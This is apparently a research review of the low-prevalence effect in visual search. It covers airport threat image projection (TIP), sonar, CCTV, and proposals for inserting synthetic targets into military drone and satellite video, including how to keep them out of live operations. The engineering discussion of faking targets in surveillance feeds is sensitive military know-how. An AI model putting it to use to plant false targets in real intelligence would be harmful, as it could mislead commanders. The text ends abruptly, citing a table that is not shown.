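When the curves have unequal widths, d' changes even if only the criterion moves. Suppose a screener has 88% hits and 10% false alarms, for a d' of 2.5. If they become stricter and their false alarms fall to 2%, their hits will fall to 75% and their d' will rise to 2.7, even though they are no better at telling threats from harmless objects. Buser recommends a related measure, dₐ, which allows for the difference in width. The choice of measure matters when judging TIP because inserting threats raises prevalence. If that makes screeners less strict, d' could fall and make TIP appear to have harmed their skill.

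### When fictional threats look fake

Screeners who learn to spot badly inserted images could score well on TIP without being good at finding weapons. To see how often the images look wrong, Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate a sample of 600 TIP images from 14 X-ray machines at a European airport. The screeners rated 24% as having visible insertion errors (artefacts) and 26% as showing unrealistic scenarios, such as a bomb lying openly on a tray. In total, 34% had at least one of these problems.

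These ratings show that screeners can see the flaws when asked about them, but not that they use the flaws at work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this by giving the same 600 images to 83 other screeners in a simulated task. Each screener saw some of the images with the threat and others without it, mixed with ordinary bags so that a quarter of all images contained a threat. The researchers then estimated how each image feature affected the chance of missing the threat.

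Placement artefacts, in which the threat appears to pass through another object, made no measurable difference. Alignment artefacts, in which the threat lies at an odd angle to everything around it, made threats easier to find. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest that an odd angle attracts attention before the screener has recognised the object, whereas the screener has to see a bomb before noticing that it passes through a shoe.

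Alignment artefacts had a small effect on scores. Removing one would raise an image's miss rate by about 6.5 percentage points, according to the researchers' model. Since about one image in six had one, removing them all would raise the airport's overall miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%. Artefacts can't explain most hits, because screeners at that airport found 88% of fictional threats, far more than the share of images with artefacts.

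Easy bags inflated the scores much more than artefacts did. Excluding bags with little in them lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points. A random insertion often lands in a nearly empty bag or on a tray of loose items, while someone smuggling a weapon would probably choose a cluttered bag. Inserting more threats into images of fuller bags would reduce both problems, since only 6% of images of moderately or very complex bags had artefacts. The software would have to measure each bag's complexity before choosing it.

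The researchers did not add or remove artefacts in this experiment, so their estimates depend on how well the model separated artefacts from other features of the same images. The images also came from older single-view machines, and newer scanners may produce different artefacts.

In 2008, Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues raised a similar concern about easy bags in *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance*. They analysed about 16,000 insertions from a large European airport and found that hit rates depended strongly on the threat's orientation and on how much of it other objects covered. They warned that TIP scores may not closely match performance when someone deliberately hides a threat in a difficult bag.

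### Scores compared with covert tests

In a covert test, someone working for an airport or a government tries to carry a real prohibited item through security without the screeners knowing. These tests are closer to screeners' actual job than TIP is. Buser and colleagues compared TIP scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests that the airport itself had run at the X-ray position. For each test, they used the screener's TIP insertions from the six months before and after it.

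Screeners found the item in 79% of tests. Those with a TIP hit rate one standard deviation higher had almost 1.5 times the odds of finding it, after adjusting for the difficulty of the test, the type of item, the checkpoint and the machine. Starting from 79%, that means a detection rate of about 85% for a screener one standard deviation above average and about 72% for a screener one standard deviation below. TIP scores therefore help predict who will find real items, though many screeners with good scores will still miss one.

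This is the best evidence that TIP measures something useful, but it comes from one airport. Earlier results were mixed. Buser and colleagues report that Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert tests in one dataset in 2017 and none in a second.

Screeners had higher hit rates for fictional threats than in the covert tests, so Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who finds 90% of fictional threats to find 90% of real ones. The hit rate for fictional threats is better for ranking screeners than for estimating how many weapons get through.

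TIP is also the only practical way to rank screeners, because covert tests are scarce. The screeners in this comparison averaged 2.5 covert tests each over four years, compared with more than 1,000 insertions. Two or three tests are too few to judge a screener. But covert tests can check hand searches and pat-downs, which TIP cannot.

Government covert tests at US airports have produced miss rates of up to 95%, compared with 21% at this airport. The gap between the US figure and a typical TIP score does not measure how much TIP overstates detection, because a government test can involve the whole checkpoint and 95% is only the worst result.

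Hit rates in covert tests also depend heavily on the tests' difficulty. Buser and colleagues' model predicted a hit rate of about 82% at the lowest of three difficulty grades and 35% at the highest for otherwise identical tests. Two testing programmes could therefore report very different rates for equally good screeners. Showing what TIP contributes would require running the same tests at comparable checkpoints with and without it.

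### What TIP data show about long shifts

Researchers have also used TIP to study how long people can screen before they start missing more threats. EU rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) say in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that the limit probably came from research on vigilance tasks rather than on X-ray screening.

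Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed TIP data from sessions of up to 30 minutes at an airport. Buser and colleagues report that the study found a stable hit rate when screeners inspected few images per minute. When they inspected more than 5.4 per minute, the hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. This result shows how well screeners found inserted threats late in a busy session, but not whether TIP improved their detection.

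The same is true of Buser and colleagues' own four-month trial, in which screeners at another airport worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. One group of 22 could screen for up to an hour and stop when they felt tired, and a control group of 19 kept to about 20 minutes. The first group's sessions averaged 35 minutes. That group's average TIP hit rate was 85.5%, against 85.7% for the control group. Given how much individual screeners varied, the trial could have missed a true difference of about four percentage points.

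Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when the workload was high. The screeners also sped up and sent fewer bags for a search, so they may have started to need stronger evidence before sending a bag, or become less thorough, rather than less able to recognise threats. Most said about 30 minutes was the best session length.

In the one-hour laboratory test with 71 screeners, half took ten-minute breaks and half worked straight through. Detection did not decline in either group, but those without breaks reported more distress. CASRA cautions that managing an hour once does not mean someone can do it several times a day for months.

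That test also varied prevalence, which is more informative about TIP. When threats appeared in half the bags instead of one in eight, the screeners found more of them and raised more false alarms. The researchers had told them the prevalence in advance, but part of the shift in criterion developed only during the first 20 to 40 minutes. This confirms that prevalence affects working screeners, at least when they search simulated bags for pictures of threats. However, airports insert threats into only 1% to 4% of bags, far fewer than even the lower prevalence in the test, so the size of the effect may be different there.

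*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts only four real-world studies of whether performance declines during a long watch, although Medline, a database of medical research, lists 608 papers on the subject. Field research on rare targets is difficult because real targets seldom appear and an experiment must not put anyone at risk. TIP makes some of this research possible. The authorities allowed Buser and colleagues to run their trial only if they monitored detection throughout.

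### Does TIP help screeners find real threats?

People in the field often treat TIP's effectiveness as settled. Wang, introducing a method of adding threats to CT scans, writes that TIP "has been shown to be highly effective" at evaluating screeners and improving their detection. Buser also writes in a thesis that TIP raises the chances of detection, citing Cutler and Paddock (2009) and an article by Schwaninger. Buser and colleagues were more careful in 2025, when they cited Cutler and Paddock for the aim of reducing the effect of rarity, not as evidence that TIP achieves it.

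There are good reasons to expect some benefit from threat image projection. Newly trained US officers found a larger share of threats when threats were common, and students in the probe experiments found more of the real targets that resembled the inserted ones. Feedback and scoring may also motivate screeners. An old TSA web page, *Threat Image Projection*, presents the daily tests as a way to keep officers "focused and attentive" and to shape their training.

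TIP could improve security by guiding training, even if the insertions themselves had no effect on anyone's search. An airport with reliable scores can see who needs help and which threats its screeners keep missing, and focus training on those. This benefit depends on whether training works. In a test of 200 screeners at five European sites, Schwaninger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between hours of computer-based training and detection performance. The correlation doesn't prove that training caused the difference, because better screeners may also train more.

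None of these studies establishes how many more real threats screeners find because of TIP. The validity study compared screeners with high and low scores, but all of them worked with TIP, so it could show whether the scores rank screeners accurately but not whether TIP makes them better. The studies of long sessions measured only the detection of inserted images, and the prevalence experiments used far more targets than an airport inserts. Because probes help selectively, improvement on the threats in the library might not extend to others.

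TIP could do harm. If screeners only ever see fictional threats, a message that an image contains no fictional threat may convince them that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues cite this risk as a reason to keep running covert tests, which remind screeners that a threat can be real. Re-inspecting bags and searching more harmless ones also takes time, which airports would have to weigh against a benefit of unknown size.

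A direct test would randomly assign screeners to different insertion rates and compare how many real items they found in covert tests. Many countries require TIP, so the test might have to compare rates of 1% and 4% instead of using a group without TIP. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting an increase in the share of items found from 79% to 84%, each group would need about 940 covert tests, and somewhat more if each screener took several. The airport in the validity study ran fewer than 1,200 usable tests in four years. Detecting a 10-point increase would take about 210 tests per group, and that airport could complete both groups in under a year and a half.

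## What is known about rare targets in military surveillance?

There is much less public research on military surveillance than on airport screening. In the closest experiments, volunteers looked for letters, students searched a burning virtual building, and people watched a display for signs of submarines or ships. None measured how often trained imagery analysts miss targets at different prevalences, so conclusions about analysts depend on how closely their work resembles these tasks.

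### How analysts review drone video

*The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (RAND, 2012) describes how the US Air Force reviewed video during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. A pilot and a sensor operator controlled each drone by satellite link, often from the other side of the world. The sensor operator pointed the camera where the "customer", usually the commander of a ground unit, wanted it. Crews at a network of about a dozen ground stations analyzed the video and sent the resulting intelligence to the units that needed it.

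Keeping one patrol in the air around the clock took up to 192 people, counting every shift and cover for leave and illness. Thirty of them were analysts who worked only on video. RAND expected that new wide-area cameras could increase the number of simultaneous views, each about as wide as an ordinary drone camera's, from fewer than 60 to nearly 4,000 by 2015. At 30 analysts per view, that would have taken about 120,000 people, so a person or a machine had to select what analysts saw.

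Some of that selection happens before any software is involved, when a commander decides what a drone will watch. An analyst whose drone is following a suspect's truck nearly always has the target in view, while one watching a long road for people planting bombs sees hours of empty video. RAND also proposed a triage system in which crews would cover an area instead of a single aircraft and could send analysts where they were most needed. If crews chose the most suspicious feeds, the analysts they called in would see targets more often than someone watching feeds at random.

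Cordova and colleagues recommended software for the same purpose. One technique they considered ready for early use was background subtraction, which removes the unchanging parts of a scene. A filter that relied on this alone would favour moving vehicles, so parked vehicles could become rarer relative to moving ones in the video that analysts see.

These two studies describe an earlier period, and a recommendation does not show that units adopted the software. In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven to apply computer vision to drone video. How such software affects target prevalence depends on whether it only marks objects or also selects which clips analysts open.

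### Searching for letters that move

Most experiments on rare targets use still images, but ships and vehicles move. In *The Low Prevalence Effect with Random Motion Stimuli in a Visual Search* (2025), Peltier, Guillory and colleagues tested whether movement worsens the low-prevalence effect. Three of the four researchers work at the US Naval Submarine Medical Research Laboratory, and they had sonar and security monitoring in mind.

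Sixty online volunteers searched displays of 25 items for a T among L-like shapes. Each display lasted seven seconds, and people pressed the space bar only if they saw a T, so they could not end a display early or press a "no" key out of habit. The items stayed still for some people, while for others they drifted in straight lines and bounced off one another. A T appeared in half of the 250 displays for some people and in 10% for others.

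In a second experiment, 18 new volunteers searched moving displays for either a T, which appeared in 10% of displays, or an L, which appeared in 40%. Peltier and colleagues compared them with the 12 people from the first experiment who had looked only for a rare T.

The last column of the table roughly corrects for guessing. It assumes that people who didn't find a T pressed the space bar as often as they did on empty displays. Under that assumption, the share of Ts they found rather than guessed is (H − F)/(1 − F), where H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate.

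| Display | Share with a T | Hits | False alarms | Hits corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 50% | 57% | 2% | 56% |
| Still | 10% | 48% | 12% | 41% |
| Moving | 50% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
| Moving | 10% | 25% | 12% | 15% |
| Moving, with an L in another 40% | 10% | 44% | 31% | 19% |

People missed more Ts when Ts were rare, and also when the items moved. Peltier and colleagues concluded that the two effects add up without making each other worse, though they advised caution. Rarity lowered the hit rate by 9 percentage points in still displays and 12 in moving ones, but the reported standard errors imply a margin of error of about 19 points on that three-point difference. Movement could therefore make the low-prevalence effect much worse without this experiment detecting it.

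Peltier and colleagues cite one earlier comparison, by Wang and Sun in 2015, which also found that movement made no difference to the size of the effect. All the items in that experiment moved in the same direction and kept their relative positions, roughly as parked vehicles appear to do when a camera pans across them. The items in the newer experiment moved independently, more like traffic.

Adding the L raised the hit rate for the rare T from 25% to 44%, but it also raised false alarms from 12% to 31%, and d' did not reliably change. After the correction for guessing, the hit rate rises only from 15% to 19%. People also used the same key for both letters, so someone who mistook an L-like shape for a real L in a display that contained a T would get credit for finding the T.

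This makes the experiment weak evidence that a common target of one type helps people find a rare target of another. In Becker's probe experiments, which had far fewer false alarms, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared as a probe.

Paavola and Moore (2025) used a task closer to an unbroken watch in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*. People monitored 8 to 20 grey discs that kept fading and brightening, and pressed a key when one stayed faint for longer than usual. They missed more of these events when the events were rare. Some people also had to respond to a red circle that occasionally flashed on the display, an idea borrowed from tests of lifeguards. This narrowed the gap in miss rates between rare and common events, but only because people missed more of the common ones. A surveillance crew that judged a remedy by whether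 it narrowed this gap could adopt one that made detection worse.

### One target in a thousand

These experiments still showed people targets far more often than many surveillance tasks would. Speed, Wheeler and colleagues tested rarer targets in *Characterizing Human Performance* (2021). At Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, they had people search 1,000 displays for a perfectly formed T among malformed ones. Depending on the group, 500, 100, 10 or one of the displays contained a target. The last display always contained one, so the researchers could compare how groups that had seen targets at different rates handled the same final trial.

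Only one of the 14 people in the rarest group found that target. The rough rule from the 2005 tool experiment would predict about eight. Fourteen results, one per person, are too few to estimate the hit rate precisely, but it was very unlikely to be near a half. Rarity may not be the only cause of the misses, because these people had also gone through 999 displays without any practice at finding a real target.

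The researchers then built a version closer to guard work. People saw 1,000 alarms from sensors around a simulated facility and judged whether each was a nuisance, such as an animal, or an attack. Again, the last alarm was always an attack. The task resembles reviewing the output of an automated filter when nearly everything it flags is harmless.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Characterizing Human Performance*, a summary of the work, says that analysts develop a "no threat" bias when false alarms are common. Eliminating false alarms would also cause a problem, it says, because an analyst might never see an alarm if the system raised them only for real attacks. The summary describes shortcomings in the simulated-facility experiment. It also says that realistic tests are hard to build well and that pilot testing matters because professionals have little time to take part.

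### Sonar watches and injected signals

Sonar operators have searched for extremely rare targets for decades. *Methods for Mitigating the Vigilance Decrement in an Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task* (2007), a review by Arrabito, Abel and Lam of Canada's defence research agency, says that days or weeks can pass without a target. Watches last two to three hours on helicopters and eight to twelve on ships and submarines. By comparison, EU rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes at a time.

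The closest military precedent for threat image projection is a sonar experiment that Mackie, Wylie and Smith published in 1994. People watched a visual display for passive sonar targets, which are ships or submarines detected by the noise they make. Arrabito and colleagues report that people detected more targets, and detected them faster, when the experimenters injected artificial signals that closely resembled real ones.

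That task was closer to imagery review than listening to sonar through headphones would be, because people were looking at a screen. The result agrees with Wilkinson's experiment on tones, in which injected signals identical to the real ones worked best. But a greater readiness to say yes could explain both the additional hits and the faster answers. Mackie and colleagues were also testing performance feedback, which accounted for most of the gain in Wilkinson's experiment.

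A sonar operator tries to detect a faint signal against noise, whereas an analyst watching drone footage of a street may see a truck clearly and still have to decide whether it is the right truck, or whether the people around it are loading bombs or vegetables. A realistic artificial signal is probably easier to make for the sonar operator's task than for the analyst's.

Even in sonar, injected signals can only resemble targets that someone already knows about. Arrabito and colleagues note that operators often don't know what a target will sound like, because an enemy may muffle it and seawater distorts it. Their review adds that researchers had tested the remedies it lists, including signal injection, in controlled laboratory experiments but had not yet established whether they work in operations.

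The number of signals per hour and the share of events that are signals usually change together, but a 1961 study by Colquhoun, described in the review, separated them. Raising the share improved detection, while raising the hourly number did not. If the same is true of imagery, playing video faster would not help, because it would increase targets and empty scenes in the same proportion. Removing empty scenes or adding targets would raise the share.

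### The case against false signals

In *The Watching*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, Gawron (2019) is more sceptical. Gawron lists false signals among the possible remedies for declining attention but calls introducing them "akin to crying wolf", because they can give operators a wrong idea of what is happening. The review also cites a simulated radar task from 1979 in which irrelevant signals made people much slower to detect real ones.

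How serious this objection is depends on what the operator learns afterwards. Unless a message quickly tells the operator that the submarine was false, as happens with airport screeners, a ship could be sent to the wrong place. The radar result applies most directly to signals people must ignore, and less to realistic targets they must report.

Gawron also warns against training with too many targets. In the research Gawron reviews, trainees who saw frequent signals came to expect them and became stricter about what counted as a signal. Once on watch, they missed weak signals. Detection declined less over time among trainees who had seen signals rarely. In the test of newly trained airport officers, by contrast, a burst of common threats improved performance, but those officers searched for rare threats immediately afterwards. A burst of targets could help for the next hour and still leave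 trainees expecting frequent targets, which would harm detection over a long watch.

The "vicious circle" hypothesis, also discussed in the review, predicts that operators' own answers could make them progressively stricter. It holds that people judge how common signals are by how often they report one. Each miss makes signals seem rarer, so operators demand more evidence and miss more. Lyu and colleagues' explanation of the coloured-dot experiments predicts the opposite, that people who say yes less often will become more lenient. Whether analysts become stricter or more lenient may depend on whether they expect the number of targets to stay constant. For example, a sonar operator who knows that the sea is usually empty has little reason to question a long run of "no" answers.

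### When the number of targets changes

Analysts may move from a busy area to a quiet one, or hear that an enemy unit has left. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, Tai, Grange and Honey (2026) tested whether accurate information is enough to change how people search after such a shift.

Forty-eight students played firefighters in a smoke-filled virtual building. They had to remove explosive cylinders and then rescue a trapped person, usually within two and a half minutes. Each trial had 25 cylinders, and the explosive ones differed from the harmless ones only in width. Half the students trained with an average of two explosive cylinders per trial and half with six. Before the test, the researchers told them truthfully whether to expect far fewer explosive cylinders than in training, far more or a similar number.

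Students who had trained with six targets and were then tested with two removed more harmless cylinders than those who had trained with two. Telling them that there were far fewer targets did not undo what they had learned. An alarm, the threat of an explosion and slower movement made the task feel harder but did not change this pattern.

Misses did not rise when explosive cylinders were rarer, but this is weak evidence that firefighters or analysts are immune to the low-prevalence effect. Every building contained at least one explosive cylinder, so students never learned to expect a building without one. They also found nearly all of the cylinders in every condition, which left little room for a difference, and each combination of training and test had only 12 students. Removing a harmless cylinder wasted a few seconds, while leaving an explosive one meant failing the mission, which favours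 a lenient criterion for judging a cylinder explosive.

The result matters for surveillance because it suggests that a briefing may not reset an analyst's expectations. Tai and colleagues suggest varying the number of targets during training to get people used to adjusting. The analogy is closest for an analyst who is starting on a new area or reviewing the output of a new filter. An analyst with years of experience may adjust more slowly than a student who has done only a few trials, or may have learned to adjust faster.

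### Satellite images and drone video

Most studies that use real overhead imagery have not examined target rarity. *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) reports four experiments on how well people find targets in video from small drones. In the first, 24 military and civilian employees at a US Air Force base watched one, two or four videos at once. Other experiments varied the size of the display and whether software pointed out possible targets. The researchers wanted to know whether one person could handle several drones, so they did not vary how rare the targets were.

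*Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016) used restaurants as the targets in satellite images. The researchers collected 2,992 images with a restaurant and ten times as many without, which would give a prevalence of 9% if people saw them in that mix. They turned the images grey because analysts work almost entirely with black-and-white ones. They took the images without restaurants from within 0.15 miles of a restaurant so that the buildings and roads would look similar. That makes a fair test of recognition, but an analyst searching a whole region would also see thousands of easily dismissed images of forest or desert. Prevalence per image would therefore be much lower in that region, even though the number of confusing images per target might be similar.

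### What depends on analogy

The claim that military analysts miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare is inferred from studies of other groups. The inference is strong because the effect appears in cytologists, radiologists, airport officers and ordinary volunteers, with both still and moving displays. The size of the effect in analysts is unknown, and miss rates from letter or X-ray searches are not reasonable estimates of it.

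The target prevalence an analyst will see after a machine filter can be calculated from the filter's error rates, but how much this will change the number of targets the analyst misses is a guess based on other tasks.

Inserted targets have a direct military precedent in sonar, but applying the sonar result to drone video or satellite images is again an analogy. Airport screening doesn't provide the missing evidence, since no one has directly measured how many more real threats screeners find because of threat image projection (TIP).

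Surveillance analysts could be less likely to miss rare targets than a lone volunteer in an experiment. They can rewind recorded video, request another aircraft pass, or use a tip from intercepted communications. Several people may also watch the same feed. However, these safeguards work best once someone is suspicious, and colleagues who all expect an empty road may all miss a person at its edge.

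A direct test would show trained analysts archived clips with known contents at two levels of target prevalence. Cordova and colleagues recommended building collections of video with known answers for testing software, and the same clips could be used to test people. The main constraint would be the analysts' time. At 1% prevalence, an analyst would have to watch nearly 17 hours of 30-second clips to see 20 targets.

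## How could synthetic targets be inserted into ISR review?

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) analysts searched real imagery with fictional targets added to it. The closest work is a US Army prototype that adds virtual vehicles and people to live video for training, and trials with security-camera operators. Any design for ISR analysts therefore has to be inferred from this work and from airport practice.

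### Trials with security cameras

In *Threat image projection in CCTV*, UK Home Office scientists Neil, Thomas and Baker (2007) proposed using TIP for closed-circuit television (CCTV). They suggested adding threat images to the live feed at random during normal shifts, to give managers a routine measure of operators' performance. In earlier tests, operators had watched filmed video and knew they were being tested, so they had probably concentrated harder than usual.

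Andrew and colleagues tried inserted images in 2003 on a realistic surveillance task from the diamond industry. The session lasted nearly four hours, according to Donald's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance*. Among people who saw the images, detection rose slightly in the second 70-minute period and fell by the end of the third, but their results did not differ significantly from a control group's.

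Donald then ran a trial with 42 working operators and 31 novices, reported in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (2015). Participants watched a 90-minute video from an industrial plant and looked for four kinds of suspicious behaviour, each visible for at most two seconds. One group saw no inserted images, a second saw images unrelated to the task, and a third saw still images of people performing the behaviours, such as bending to pick up a small object. Neither kind of image improved detection. Overall, participants found half of the target behaviours.

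People found most of the inserted images, but those who found more of them did not find more of the real behaviours. Some reported many inserted images and very few real events, and Donald suspects that they were searching almost entirely for the insertions. The thesis advises against using scores for finding inserted images to manage CCTV operators.

These inserted images were much cruder than airport TIP. They were conspicuous, appeared suddenly, often in implausible places, and came with no feedback. With about 24 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, as large as the biggest gain in the probe experiments with letters. The result is therefore weak evidence against a more realistic system, but it suggests that giving people more things to find is not enough. One concern is that false alarms were higher among operators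 from general surveillance jobs who saw images of the target behaviours.

CCTV is a reasonable comparison for drone video. RAND studied CCTV and reality television for lessons the US Air Force could apply, and recommended a shared display where the whole crew could see all the relevant video. That layout would complicate inserting synthetic targets, since the first analyst to react to one would alert everyone else to it.

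### Making a target look real

The Army prototype is a better guide to the engineering. *Augmented Reality for Force Protection Systems* (Cullen, Schaffer and colleagues, 2018) describes how it adds vehicles, people and weapon effects to video from a surveillance tower camera. A computer on the network between the camera and the operator intercepts the compressed video and decodes it into frames. It draws the virtual object to match the camera's current direction and zoom, then compresses the video again and sends it on. Because this happens on the network, the mast needs no extra equipment. The same approach could add ground targets to video from a drone too small to carry extra hardware.

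In video, unlike in an X-ray, nearer objects hide farther ones. The prototype uses a three-dimensional model of the terrain to hide a virtual truck behind a hill. But the model contains no moving objects, so a virtual truck could appear in front of a real one that should block it from view. Height also matters, because a vehicle placed one or two metres too high looks farther away than it should and too large for that distance.

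Keeping the object still while the camera moves is harder. The tower camera reports its direction to within 0.045 degrees. The resulting error on the screen depends on the zoom:

error in pixels = direction error × image width in pixels / field of view

The image is 1,920 pixels wide. With a 30-degree field of view, the error is about three pixels, which Cullen and colleagues think people would probably not notice. At the closest zoom, with a quarter-degree field of view, it is about 345 pixels, nearly a fifth of the image's width. The camera also reports its direction only five times a second, while the video runs at 30 frames a second. An analyst who zooms in on something suspicious would therefore see the fake when it is least convincing. The team planned to correct this by tracking features in the video, but had not yet done so.

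Infrared cameras add another difficulty, because an object's contrast with its surroundings changes through the day. A truck inserted with its morning heat signature would look wrong at dusk. Kider, Faulk and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal IR Energy Maps for Synthetic Virtual Training*, built artificial scenes for training Air Force intelligence officers. They calculated the lighting for different times of day, with extra detail around dawn and dusk, when objects can reach the same temperature as their background and become hard to see. The system also imitates the noise, grain and jitter of a real sensor. However, its stored light maps only cover wavelengths up to about 1,500 nanometres, and thermal cameras usually record much longer ones.

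Generative AI can make such images more quickly. Snel (2025) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add vehicles to drone images. Reale, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Video Modification in Drone and Satellite Imagery*, worked on adding, removing and changing vehicles in overhead video. Both projects aimed to produce training data for detection software. Images can be useful for training software even if they would not fool an experienced analyst. Snel suggests automated quality checks on the synthetic samples.

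Checking other sources might expose even a perfectly realistic synthetic image. If video shows a truck on a road and radar shows nothing there, the analyst will learn either that the truck is fake or, worse, that disagreements between sensors don't matter. The designers could also add the truck to the radar data, but a fake target that matches across several sensors would be much more dangerous if it got into real intelligence reporting.

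Old footage of real targets avoids most of these problems. The system could add whole archived clips to the analyst's queue, much as airports insert stored images of complete bags when screening hold baggage. Light, shadow and motion would be right. Archived clips would work best for analysts who review short clips from many places, since someone who has watched one village for months would recognise a clip from elsewhere or from another season.

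### Choosing what to insert

A library of military targets can go out of date faster than a library of pistols for airport screening, because a military force can change its vehicles, cover them with netting or move weapons in ordinary trucks. A library built from archived footage would also include only the targets somebody found. The best-disguised ones may still be in the archive unlabelled, so the library would leave out the cases analysts most need to practise, and insertions would probably do little to help analysts find them.

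Many targets are also activities. A man digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch, and what he did in the previous ten minutes may be the best evidence of which. Donald found that experienced specialists used suspicious events to predict where a target behaviour would occur, and recommends that inserted images include those earlier events. For drone video, that would mean inserting a sequence of events instead of an object, which favours staged or archived footage over pasted-in vehicles.

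The library should also contain harmless insertions, such as a farmer with a shovel. If every edited clip held a target, analysts could learn to find targets by looking for signs of editing. Harmless insertions would make those signs useless as a clue. They would also make it possible to measure false alarms, which airport TIP records poorly.

### A hypothetical year of insertions

Suppose an analyst reviews 1,000 clips per shift, one of which contains a real target. Adding synthetic targets to 20 of the others raises target prevalence from 0.1% to 2.1%. If the 20 are split equally among five types of target, each type appears about once in every 250 clips.

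Five shifts would yield 100 scored insertions, too few to support decisions about anyone's job. The scores could show sooner which synthetic targets the whole team tends to miss.

The possible benefit is harder to estimate. Over 250 shifts, the analyst would encounter 250 real targets. Under the rough rule from the 2005 tool experiment, raising prevalence from 0.1% to 2.1% would lower the miss rate by about 18 percentage points, so the analyst would find about 45 more targets. With the gains of six to eight points seen in the recent probe experiments, the analyst would find 15 to 20 more. Even that may be optimistic, because the students in those experiments saw a probe in one display out of six, and Donald's camera operators showed no measurable improvement.

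The same 250 shifts would include 5,000 fictional targets. If the message that reveals a target as fictional failed once in 1,000 times, five would remain unmarked. The analyst would find four of these and believe they were real. The analyst would also find 200 of the 250 real targets, so there would be one unmarked fictional target for every 50 real ones found. In a unit of 100 analysts, 500 fictional targets a year would go unmarked.

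### When a fiction escapes

In 2006, an airport screener in Atlanta saw what looked like an explosive on an X-ray and pressed the button that should have revealed it as a test. The system did not respond, and officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, according to AviationPros' *Glitch caused Atlanta airport shutdown*. Staff searched the bags on the belt by hand for a device that did not exist, according to Schneier's *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (2006).

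Baggage screeners can still search the bag after a synthetic threat appears on the scan. Drone video, however, may reach a commander at the same time as the analyst, and a vehicle that seems to threaten troops may prompt a decision within seconds. Revealing a minute later that the vehicle was synthetic would not undo a warning already sent by radio.

Military warning systems have had similar accidents. On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a missile attack entered the live system at NORAD, the US and Canadian air defence command. The data ran for three minutes, and eight minutes passed before NORAD was confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, traces the alarm to attack-simulation software and calls press reports that a staff member loaded the wrong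 tape a distortion. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, describes how NORAD then built a separate site for developing and testing software.

People can also keep fiction and reality apart in a crisis. On 11 September 2001, staff at a US air defence centre were responding to the hijackings when a simulated radar feed left over from an exercise started running. Someone quickly ordered them to turn off the simulation switches, according to oredigger61's *9-11*, a blog that reconstructs the day from recordings. oredigger61 concludes that the centre had little difficulty separating the exercise from real events. The staff knew which feed was simulated and could switch it off at their own screens, whereas an analyst looking at an unmarked fictional truck would not know it was fictional or be able to switch it off.

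The strongest safeguard would be to insert synthetic targets only into recorded video that nobody is using for a current operation. Inserting them into a delayed stream is a weaker option, because the delay leaves time to reveal that a target is synthetic but also delays real warnings. In either case, other users should receive their video from a point before the insertion computer, so that the synthetic target appears only on the analyst's screen.

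Each altered clip also needs a tag that the analyst cannot see until the reveal. According to *Standards for Motion*, US military standards already require video to carry metadata, and the tag could go there. The tag would not help if someone took a screenshot or described the clip over the phone, so the system should check the clip against a log of insertions as soon as the analyst marks a target, before they can send a report or discuss it with anyone.

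An ISR system should show explicitly whether a reported target was inserted or original. When the Atlanta screener's button did nothing, staff could not tell whether there was a real bomb or the software had failed. An ISR system could display either "inserted" or "original" and hold the report if neither message appeared. Holding a report is acceptable for archived video but could lead to deaths in a live operation, which is another reason to keep insertions out of live feeds.

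Synthetic targets that the analyst misses need the same treatment. At an 80% hit rate, the analyst would miss 1,000 of the 5,000. If the altered clips stayed in the archive, another analyst might find a synthetic target months later, or engineers might use the clips to train the next filter. The system should keep the originals and delete the altered copies at the end of each shift.

None of these computers should be able to send coordinates to a targeting system. If a second check also failed once in 1,000 times, independently of the first, it would cut escapes per analyst from five a year to one in 200 years. Two checks that read the same log would not be independent, because a fault in the log would make both fail.

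### Before or after the filter

If a machine filter chooses the clips an analyst sees, the placement of insertions determines what they measure. Suppose the filter passes 95% of targets and the analyst finds 80% of those. Insertions placed before the filter test both together:

0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76

If 20 fictional targets were inserted before the filter during a shift, the filter would discard one and the analyst would find about 15 of the other 19. If they were inserted after the filter, all 20 would reach the analyst, who would find 16, a hit rate of 80%. That rate is a fair measure of the analyst's performance, but it does not account for what the filter discards.

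Inserting synthetic targets before the filter is more informative if the system also logs which ones the filter passed. Without that log, a combined detection rate of 76% could mean that the filter passes 95% of the targets and the analyst finds 80% of those, or that the filter passes 80% and the analyst finds 95%. The analyst's task needs work in the first case, and the filter needs work in the second.

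The result is accurate only if the filter responds to synthetic images as it does to real ones. The filter may detect synthetic targets more easily, especially if engineers trained it on images from the same generator and it learned that generator's traces. Decoding and recompressing altered clips could also leave a trace, unless every clip goes through the same process. The filter can also miss synthetic targets more often than real ones if their texture or noise differs from that of the real photographs it was trained on. The table gives invented examples for an analyst who finds 80% of the targets that pass the filter.

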